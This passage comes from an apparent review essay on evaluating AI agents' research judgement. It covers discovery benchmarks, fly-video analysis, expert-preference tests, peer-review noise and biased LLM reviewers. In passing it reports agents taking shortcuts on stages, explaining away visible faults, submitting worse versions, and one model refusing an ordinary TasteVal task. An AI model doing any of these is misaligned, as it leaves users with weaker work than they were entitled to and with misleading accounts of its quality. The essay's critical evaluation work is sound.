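Here y_i is the true value of the design in position i, and designs below the baseline τ add zero to the sum. The score is this sum divided by the sum for a perfect ranking. Suppose k is 3 and three designs exceed the baseline, by 3, 2 and 1. In the right order, they give 3 + 1.26 + 0.5 = 4.76. A program that puts two designs below the baseline first and the best design third gets 1.5, for a score of about 0.32. The protein campaign uses the top 20 and requires a score of 0.70.

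Wen and Liu tested ten combinations of model and harness, with three trials per campaign. Of the 180 trials, 51 passed both the discovery and learning gates. GPT-6 Astra did best, passing both in 72% of its trials, followed by Opus 5.5 with 67%. Of the other 129 trials, 29 failed only the discovery gate, 34 only the learning gate, and 66 both.

| Campaign | Passed both, of 30 | Failed discovery only | Failed learning only | Failed both |
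|---|---|---|---|---|
| DNA-cutting enzyme | 8 | 5 | 0 | 17 |
| Lead-sensing protein | 7 | 14 | 0 | 9 |
| Catalysts for making propylene | 6 | 1 | 19 | 4 |
| Conditions for a chemical reaction | 12 | 5 | 2 | 11 |
| Catalysts for making oxygen | 13 | 0 | 13 | 4 |
| Magnetic alloys | 5 | 4 | 0 | 21 |

### Why finding and predicting come apart

The discovery gate depends on the designs the agent chose to measure, and the learning gate on designs it never saw. An agent can collect successes quickly by measuring close relatives of the first good design, but these may teach it little about the rest of the pool. To learn where good designs end, it may have to measure some that it expects to fail, which uses up measurements that could have found successes.

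An agent can find good designs and still predict badly, as the oxygen campaign shows. The program had to rank catalysts from a region that the agent could not measure. In 13 trials, the agent found enough good catalysts elsewhere, but the program failed at this ranking. Even choosing measurements with full knowledge of the results does not guarantee a good prediction. Wen and Liu did this for the reaction campaign, and their selection scored more than twice the discovery threshold, but a simple predictor fitted to those measurements failed the learning gate.

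An agent can also predict well but fail to find enough distinct variants. In the enzyme campaign, Sonnet 5.5 once scored 0.512 for its ranking, above the required 0.42, and found 195 active variants, more than the required 190. But many were near-copies of one another, so they came from only 142 families, short of the required 175. In the protein campaign, a slow start is hard to make up. If only two of the first ten variants qualify, the agent needs 19 of the remaining 20. In the successful trials, about 70% of the first batch qualified on average, while the unsuccessful trials reached that rate only in the last batch.

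The alloy campaign was the hardest. Good alloys lie in two separate regions, and published work points to one of them. An agent that finds only this region can score at most 0.25 on discovery, below the 0.60 it needs. In 9 of the 30 trials, the agent never reached the other region. An experienced researcher might also start with the known region, but would ideally set aside a few measurements to look elsewhere.

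Wen and Liu set the thresholds so that their own reference strategy would pass all six campaigns, and it did. With the data divided differently, it passed the reaction campaign in only 18 of 24 cases, so some of the agents' failures may be bad luck. Wen and Liu estimate that an expert would need 8 to 12 hours per campaign, but they did not test any experts. Experts would not necessarily do better than a program, since in an earlier head-to-head study they cite, a statistical search method beat expert chemists at choosing reaction conditions.

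Five of the campaigns return recorded measurements, and the sixth uses a model of the experiment, so the agents never had to deal with a contaminated sample or a broken instrument. Models may also have seen the published data in training. More importantly for testing judgement, the agents knew both gates in advance, whereas in a real laboratory somebody has to decide how many good designs are enough and whether a prediction is worth having.

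### Looking at an image and judging it

In *A case study of evaluating AI agents on a neuroscience data-to-discovery pipeline*, Horstmann, Lin and colleagues (2026) found that agents improved their work when they had a measure of progress and often stalled when they had to judge progress by eye. The agents wrote software for seven stages of a fruit fly study, from raw video to a statistical test of whether changing the activity of certain nerve cells with light affects how the flies walk. Four agents, each pairing a harness with either Opus 4.6 or GPT-5.4, attempted each stage three times.

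In keypoint tracking, the software locates 21 points on each fly's body. The agents could use labelled examples and a measure of error. In every trial with more than one version, the last version was better than the first, and in 9 of 11 the agent submitted its best one. Several submissions matched or beat the scientists' software.

The body-tracking task requires software that follows several flies through a video without mixing them up. The agents had no labelled examples and no measure of error. A scientist in that position would draw the tracked positions over the video and look for mistakes. All 12 trials failed. Eight trials produced more than one version of the software. Six of those did not submit their best version, including four that submitted one worse than their first.

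The agents did look at images, sometimes often. Horstmann and colleagues defined three ways these visual checks fail. A check is mistargeted if the image cannot answer the agent's question, such as when the agent uses a single frame to see whether two flies swapped identities. In a latent miss, the image shows a real fault, but the agent overlooks or misreads it. A fault is dismissed if the agent notices it but explains it away as harmless. In every stage where agents viewed images, these failures outnumbered the checks that led to a correct repair. One submitted tracker placed its markers beside the flies and often marked flies that weren't there.

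Better vision might reduce latent misses, but the other two are failures of reasoning. More visual information did not reliably help in EngiWorld either. On tasks that came without a drawing, GPT-5.6 Sol's score fell from 48.1 to 41.5 when it could view images of its own designs. An image can show that a hole is missing but cannot confirm a hole's exact depth, and Gao and colleagues suggest that images can also prompt unnecessary changes.

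Agents probably did badly at body tracking partly because flies that cross and hide each other are hard to follow, and not only because the task had no score. They almost always passed the stage that computes features of the flies' behaviour, which had no score but came with exact equations. They passed only 2 of 12 trials at dividing each leg's movement into steps, even though they had labelled examples. However, Horstmann and colleagues also found that solutions tended to fall short when the instructions left out the criteria for success, and that agents could monitor their own work once the instructions included them. A fairer test would give agents the same body-tracking task with and without a score.

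As in EngiWorld, agents did worse when they had to link several stages. In the full project, the final statistical test failed every time, even when Horstmann and colleagues supplied correct body tracking. With correct results from all the earlier stages, it passed in three of six trials. The agents also took shortcuts, such as training a network for fewer rounds, on stages they had handled well separately.

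### Human work behind a reported discovery

In all of these tests, the evaluators know what they gave the agent, but it can be much harder to tell what a model contributed to a reported discovery. In September 2026, Reuters reported that Anthropic had credited Claude with helping to discover a novel enzyme system (*Anthropic says Claude AI helped discover novel enzyme system*). The New York Times published a different account that month (*Did Anthropic's AI really make a scientific discovery on its own?*). A research group in Copenhagen says it had studied the system for four years and had shared its findings with Claude.

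Both accounts could be true, since Anthropic said that Claude had helped, and a model can help finish work that people have largely prepared. But the group's account matters for any claim about Claude's judgement, because if the researchers had already recognised that the system was worth studying and told Claude what was unusual about it, they had made the choice that agents find hardest to make alone. Claude may still have added a step that the group had missed. Checking this would require a dated record of what the group gave Claude and what Claude concluded from it. Autonomous Science Bench provides such a record, because its starting data are fixed and the laboratory's ledger lists every measurement the agent ordered.

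## How to test whether an agent lacks judgement

A complete record of a project shows what an agent decided, but often not why the project failed. An agent that drops a promising detector after a small test may have misjudged how much such a test can show. But it may also have had a bug in its code, been unaware of a better dataset, or lost its notes because of the harness. It may have thought its instructions demanded a quick paper, been running out of money, or been working on a question with no good answer. Kirgis and colleagues had full logs of their shadow evaluations and still disagreed about what the agents lacked.

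### Ruling out other explanations

An evaluator can test each explanation by changing one part of the set-up and repeating the project.

| Possible cause | Control | Remaining doubt |
|---|---|---|
| Weak coding | Have one strong coding agent carry out everybody's experiments | Researchers who never see the code may miss clues in it |
| Missing knowledge | Supply the relevant papers, code and data, and check in the log that the agent opened them | The agent may need knowledge that nobody has written down |
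| Poor harness | Repeat the project with another harness, and restart the agent if it stops early | Both harnesses may be poor |
| Unclear instructions | State the conditions for success | This makes part of the judgement for the agent |
| Too small a budget | Add time and money and see whether the work improves | The agent may not use them |
| Unanswerable question | Choose a question that somebody has answered, or have experts try it under the same limits | The experts may have needed luck |

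Welleck and colleagues used several of these controls in *Into the Unknown*, their benchmark of open problems from US national laboratories. The agent receives the paper it has to follow up and that paper's code and data. Scientists advised on how much computing power each problem needs, and there is no time limit. If an agent stops before it judges its work complete, the harness restarts it, for up to five rounds. The instructions also state every condition that the new paper must meet. None of the agents' 135 papers met them all, and lack of time or vague instructions can hardly explain that. But no published study has carried out these follow-ups, so nobody has shown that the conditions can be met.

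Kirgis and colleagues reduced this risk by choosing questions that researchers had already worked on for months. Those researchers also helped set the budget. They thought it was enough for a substantive answer to one question from their paper, but nobody has tested this by having a person try.

Ruling out all six explanations doesn't prove that an agent has poor judgement, because there may be a seventh. A more direct test is to have an expert make one decision for the agent, such as which hypothesis to pursue, and let the agent do the rest. In other runs, the agent gets a randomly chosen decision, worded just as confidently. If the expert's decision helps much more than the random one, the agent's own choice was probably holding it back. Garikaparthi and colleagues did half of this test when they told GPT-5 the core idea of each withheld method. GPT-5 still mostly failed, which suggests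 that the problem was execution.

### What each design isolates

Evaluators have tried at least seven ways of measuring how well agents do research, and each leaves out something that matters.

| Design | What it isolates | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed-score task | Ability to improve a known measure | Choice of the question and the measure |
| Blind peer review | Whether a finished paper convinces reviewers who don't know who wrote it | Failed papers that nobody submitted, and errors that reviewers have no time to find |
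| Shadow evaluation | Progress on a real question, as judged by people who know it well | Which ability was lacking |
| Scientists' rubric | Whether a paper meets conditions set in advance | Merits and faults that nobody listed |
| Decision fork | One choice between two directions | Noticing that there is a choice, or thinking of a third direction |
| Split between researcher and coder | Design and interpretation of experiments | Choice of the problem, and clues in the code |
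| Agreement with expert preferences | Whether a model prefers what experienced people prefer | Whether those people are right |

In general, the better a test design isolates one decision, the less it resembles a research project. A shadow evaluation includes nearly everything a researcher does, so a failure can have many causes. A failure on a decision fork has far fewer possible causes, but someone has already identified the decision and described both options.

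Decision forks seem to measure something that ordinary tests of agents miss. Pan and colleagues compared 11 models' accuracy on their forks with the models' scores on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software problems. The correlation was 0.63, so one score accounts for about 39% of the variation in the other. The four models that did best on SWE-bench Verified scored within 4.0 points of each other on that test but differed by up to 10.7 points on the forks. Some of this mismatch may be noise, since 11 models is a small sample and both tests are imperfect.

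The two kinds of test also work well together. After an agent fails a shadow evaluation, an evaluator could pick out the main decisions from the log and ask experts what they would have chosen, without telling them what happened next. If the experts mostly chose as the agent did, the failure would be only weak evidence of poor judgement.

Rubrics make open-ended work easier to grade, but a strict rubric magnifies small grading errors. In Welleck and colleagues' benchmark, a paper counts as valid only if it passes every item. If a rubric had 40 items and the grader judged each one correctly 98% of the time, a perfect paper would pass only about 45% of the time (0.98⁴⁰). They average four gradings of each item, which reduces random errors but not mistakes the grader makes every time. A looser version of the grading requires a paper to pass only 90% of the items for each condition.

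### Agreement with expert preferences

When no outcome shows which choice was better, an evaluator can check whether a model makes the same choices as experienced people. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026), a benchmark unrelated to Pan and colleagues' TASTE-BENCH, did this for AI safety research. Ten researchers with six months to four years of experience in the field scored 135 research proposals written by Opus 4.6. Four researchers judged each group of three proposals. They first worked alone, then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores.

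Before the discussions, when one researcher preferred a proposal, a researcher from the other pair shared that preference 53% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Baig and colleagues analysed the discussions and found that someone had misread a proposal in 17% of disagreements. In another 23%, the researchers had different expectations, for example about how well a technique would generalize. After the discussions, agreement reached 68% for judgments that a researcher made with strong confidence. Baig and colleagues then kept only the 92 pairs of proposals that a confident researcher had scored at least two points apart on a five-point scale. Estimated agreement on these pairs was 77%.

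The best model, Fable 5, chose the researchers' favourite in 60% of the pairs, and nearly all the others were too close to 50% to distinguish from guessing. Because there were so few pairs, each model's result is uncertain by about 10 points either way. Fable 5 is only just better than chance and probably worse than the researchers.

Part of the shortfall may come from the models not following the rubric. Each proposal answered a prompt, such as a question about why a safety test misses new attacks. Under the rubric, the models were not supposed to focus on how well a proposal answered its prompt, but they did when both proposals had the same prompt. Removing the prompt raised accuracy by 17 points, though on only 18 pairs. On the 74 pairs with different prompts, Fable 5 scored 69%.

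Baig and colleagues also chose the pairs in a way that favours people. They kept the pairs that a researcher found easy to tell apart, and a model may find different pairs easy.

An agent can agree closely with experts and still make poor choices. For example, a model that always agreed with the majority of Wen and colleagues' experts would have picked the better research idea no more often than chance.

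### How much reviewers disagree

Peer reviewers disagree so often that a single acceptance is weak evidence of quality. The organisers of NeurIPS measured this twice by sending the same papers to two independent committees. *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review* (Cortes and Lawrence, 2021) reports that in 2014 the committees disagreed on whether to accept 43 of 166 papers, or 26%. *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary as the Field Has Grown?* (Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues, 2023) reports that in a larger experiment in 2021 they disagreed on 203 of 882 papers, or 23%. If the committees had accepted papers at random at the same rate, they would have disagreed on 35% of them.

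In both years, one committee would have rejected about half of the papers that the other accepted. Not all of these were borderline. In 2021, the two committees reached opposite decisions on 24 papers, each unanimously.

Cortes and Lawrence used the 2014 scores to estimate how much of a score depends on the reviewer. They split the score that reviewer j gives paper i into three parts:

y_ij = f_i + b_j + e_ij.

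Here f is the quality that all reviewers see in the paper, b is how generous the reviewer generally is, and e is the reviewer's personal opinion of this paper. The estimated variances were 1.28 for f, 0.24 for b and 1.27 for e. So even after correcting for generosity, half of the variation in scores comes from opinions that other reviewers do not share. This is a reason for caution about the shadow evaluations, where one person graded each paper.

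Reviewers were better at recognising poor papers than good ones. Scores had no measurable relation to citations seven years later for the accepted papers from 2014, whereas higher scores went with more citations for rejected papers that appeared elsewhere. Citations are a crude measure of quality, but the pattern suggests that a clear rejection, like those in the shadow evaluations, is more informative than an acceptance.

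Developers can also exploit the noise by submitting many papers. In 2021, a paper that one committee rejected had about a 15% chance of being accepted by the other. If a developer submitted ten such papers, the chance of at least one acceptance would be 1 − 0.85¹⁰, or about 80%. Many agents' papers are probably worse than a typical rejected paper, which would lower the chance, but an agent can easily write more of them. As Kirgis and colleagues point out, the developer can then announce the acceptance without mentioning the rejections.

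The developers of AI Scientist-v2, an agent system that writes whole research papers, reported submitting three of its papers to a conference workshop in 2025, one of which scored above the acceptance threshold. A more informative count would also include any papers discarded before submission. The simplest safeguard against selective reporting is to register every run in advance and report its outcome.

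### Language models as reviewers

Language models can review papers cheaply, but they tend to be generous. *AI-Assisted Peer Review Across Research Communities* (2026) counts reviews that contain phrases such as "highly recommend" or "significant contribution". For papers from ICLR, another large machine-learning conference, such phrases appeared in 94% of reviews by a Llama model, 42% by a Qwen model, 32% by a GPT model and 23% by people. In *Do LLMs Favor LLMs?* (2026), reviews written entirely by models gave papers of every quality higher scores than people did, and the scores hardly rose as the papers got better.

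This generosity can look like a preference for AI-written work. *AI for Auto-Research* (2026), a survey of the field, cites evidence that models favour AI-written papers mostly because they are lenient towards weak papers in general. *LitReview Arena* (2026) found a more extreme mismatch between experts and a model judge in literature reviews. Experts ranked the human drafts first, but a model judging the same kind of drafts for overall usefulness gave people a rating of 310 and GPT-5.2 a rating of 2,490, on a scale like the one used in chess. A study that relied on this judge would have concluded that GPT-5.2 writes far better literature reviews than people do.

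Other studies find closer agreement. *Style over Substance?* (2026) compares reviewers' scores, rescaled from 0 to 1, for 504 ICLR papers. It defines agreement as 1 minus the gap between a reviewer's score and the average of the other human reviewers' scores. Agreement was 0.882 for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 0.835 for human reviewers.

However, a reviewer can do well on this measure by giving every paper a middling score. If the average human scores for three papers are 0.3, 0.5 and 0.7, a reviewer who gives each paper 0.5 has an agreement of 0.867 without telling any of them apart. Models do seem to avoid extreme scores. *How Closely Do LLM Reviews Align with Human Peer Review?* (2026) found that three models used a narrower range of scores than people did, although all three rated accepted papers higher than rejected ones. Sonnet 4.6 predicted acceptance with an AUROC of 0.71, compared with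 0.5 for guessing.

Adding more reviews by the same model doesn't fix a bias they share. *Towards End-to-End Automation of AI Research* (2026) combines five model-written reviews into one, which evens out random differences but doesn't remove any leniency common to all five. Welleck and colleagues' grader, GPT-6 Astra, raises another concern because it was also one of the nine agents under test, and its papers passed the check for honest reporting more often than any other agent's. Those papers may well have been the most honest, but the result would be more convincing if a grader from another company agreed.

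An evaluator can test whether a model reviewer recognises good research by giving it papers of known quality. In a shadow evaluation, these could include the original researchers' paper, with their names removed, and several papers that experts had rejected. The evaluator should keep the prompt and settings the same throughout, because *Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation* (2026) warns that undocumented choices of this kind can change how well a reviewer appears to perform.

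### Clues that give away the answer

A model can sometimes score well on a test of taste without using taste. Wu, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *How to Build a Benchmark That Actually Measures Taste*, found this when they audited a benchmark made by their own company, Chance AI. The benchmark tests visual taste and related kinds of design judgement by asking a model to choose the better of two items, such as posters, logos or book covers. Three experts had judged 250 pairs.

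The experts' favourite came first in 95.6% of the pairs, so a program that always chose the first item would score 0.956 without opening any images. Another program, which only looked for a telltale word in the file names, scored 0.912.

Both faults are easy to correct by shuffling the items and renaming the files. On the pairs where Wu and colleagues tried their shuffling tool, the favoured item came first in 49.5% of cases, down from 91.6%. But even after shuffling, all five models they tested got every pair right in three of the four subject areas. Those pairs were too easy to separate models with good taste from models with adequate taste, so the benchmark will need harder ones.

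Tests of research judgement can contain similar clues. The better idea might have a longer description because someone wrote it after seeing the results. Before testing any model, evaluators can check for such clues by scoring a few simple programs that ignore the content. The order of the options can also affect a model's answer, even when the right answers are evenly spread across positions. In TASTE, reversing the order of two proposals changed some models' stated probabilities by up to 25 percentage points. Pan and colleagues therefore give credit only if a model is right in both orders.

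### A fair human baseline

An agent's failure is better evidence of missing judgement if experienced people succeed with the same tools and budget. These people should be specialists in the problem, since an expert in vision may have poor intuitions about language data.

TasteVal comes closest to this. It gave experts and models the same coding agent and computing time. Jaffe and Sherburn chose experts whose research was directly related to their task and paid them to spend 4 to 16 hours on the literature before they started. The experts could not use AI to design experiments or interpret results. This gives a clean comparison between people and models, but a laboratory deciding whether to replace a researcher would also want to know how well that researcher does with AI help.

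One attempt per person is rarely enough, because a good researcher can have a bad week. Evaluators also have to decide whether to compare best or average results, preferably before they see any. Suppose agents and experts are equally good and their scores follow the same bell curve. The best of six agent runs will average 1.27 standard deviations above the mean, so it will usually beat a single expert attempt. The best of three expert attempts will average 0.85 standard deviations above the mean, so the average agent run will look worse than it is. Jaffe and Sherburn's best-expert baseline is biased against agents in the same way. Comparing averages with averages, or the best of three with the best of three, avoids the problem.

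Both groups must also attempt the same tasks. Opus 5.5 refused one of TasteVal's eight tasks, so Jaffe and Sherburn also compared it with the experts on the other seven. On those seven, its compute multiplier was 2.25 instead of 2.30, so the refusal made little difference.

A shadow evaluation could also include a human baseline. Several researchers who had not seen the original paper would get the same question and budget as the agent, and the same six days. An editor could put all the papers into a similar style, as Si and colleagues did with research proposals, and the original researchers would then grade them without knowing which ones an agent wrote.

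### A two-by-two test

If agents rely on a score because they lack judgement, their performance should drop more than experts' when the score is hidden. Testing this takes four groups: agents and experts who can see the score, and agents and experts who cannot. TasteVal includes all of these except experts who cannot see the score.

The numbers below are invented. On each of four tasks, a naive solution gets 0 and the best known solution gets 100. A hidden program scores everyone's final work, including that of those who saw no scores while working.

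| Task (invented scores) | Agents, score shown | Agents, score withheld | Experts, score shown | Experts, score withheld | Agents' extra loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 85 | 15 | 78 | 70 | 62 |
| B | 80 | 54 | 72 | 60 | 14 |
| C | 75 | 57 | 74 | 64 | 8 |
| D | 80 | 74 | 76 | 66 | −4 |
| Average | 80 | 50 | 75 | 65 | 20 |

The agents' extra loss is their own loss minus the experts' loss:

(80 − 50) − (75 − 65) = 20 points.

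The agents are slightly ahead of the experts when both have the score, but without it the agents lose 30 points and the experts lose 10. If this pattern were reliable, it would suggest that the agents lack some judgement that the experts have, such as knowing how to measure their own progress. If both groups lost 30 points, the score would be equally useful to both. If the agents were 20 points behind in both conditions, the cause would more likely be something the score does not affect, such as weak coding.

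A large extra loss could still have another cause, such as the agents misunderstanding the version without the score. To check, the evaluator could give another group of agents a measure of progress built by one of the experts who worked without the score. If these agents did nearly as well as those with the real score, the missing skill was probably building a good measure.

The result can also depend on whether the evaluator measures losses in points or percentages. If agents fell from 80 to 40 and experts from 40 to 20, the agents would lose twice as many points, but both groups would lose half their score. The evaluator should therefore choose the measure in advance. In the invented table, percentages lead to the same conclusion as points, since the agents keep 63% of their score and the experts keep 87%.

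Four tasks are too few to make this conclusion secure. The extra losses of 62, 14, 8 and −4 have a standard deviation of about 29, which divided by the square root of 4 gives a standard error of 14.5. The 95% interval extends 3.18 standard errors either side of the average of 20, from −26 to 66. The data are therefore consistent with the agents having much worse judgement than the experts, the same judgement, or better judgement. Most of the average comes from task A, and without it the average extra loss is 6 points.

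Finding out whether task A is typical requires more tasks, because more runs on the same four would only measure each loss more precisely. With 16 tasks and the same average and spread, the interval would run from about 5 to 35, which excludes zero.

A test of that size would cost about $876,000 in expert attempts. Unlike an agent, an expert can't attempt both versions of a task without remembering the first, so each version needs different experts. With three experts per version, 16 tasks would take 96 expert attempts, at TasteVal's average of $9,123 each.
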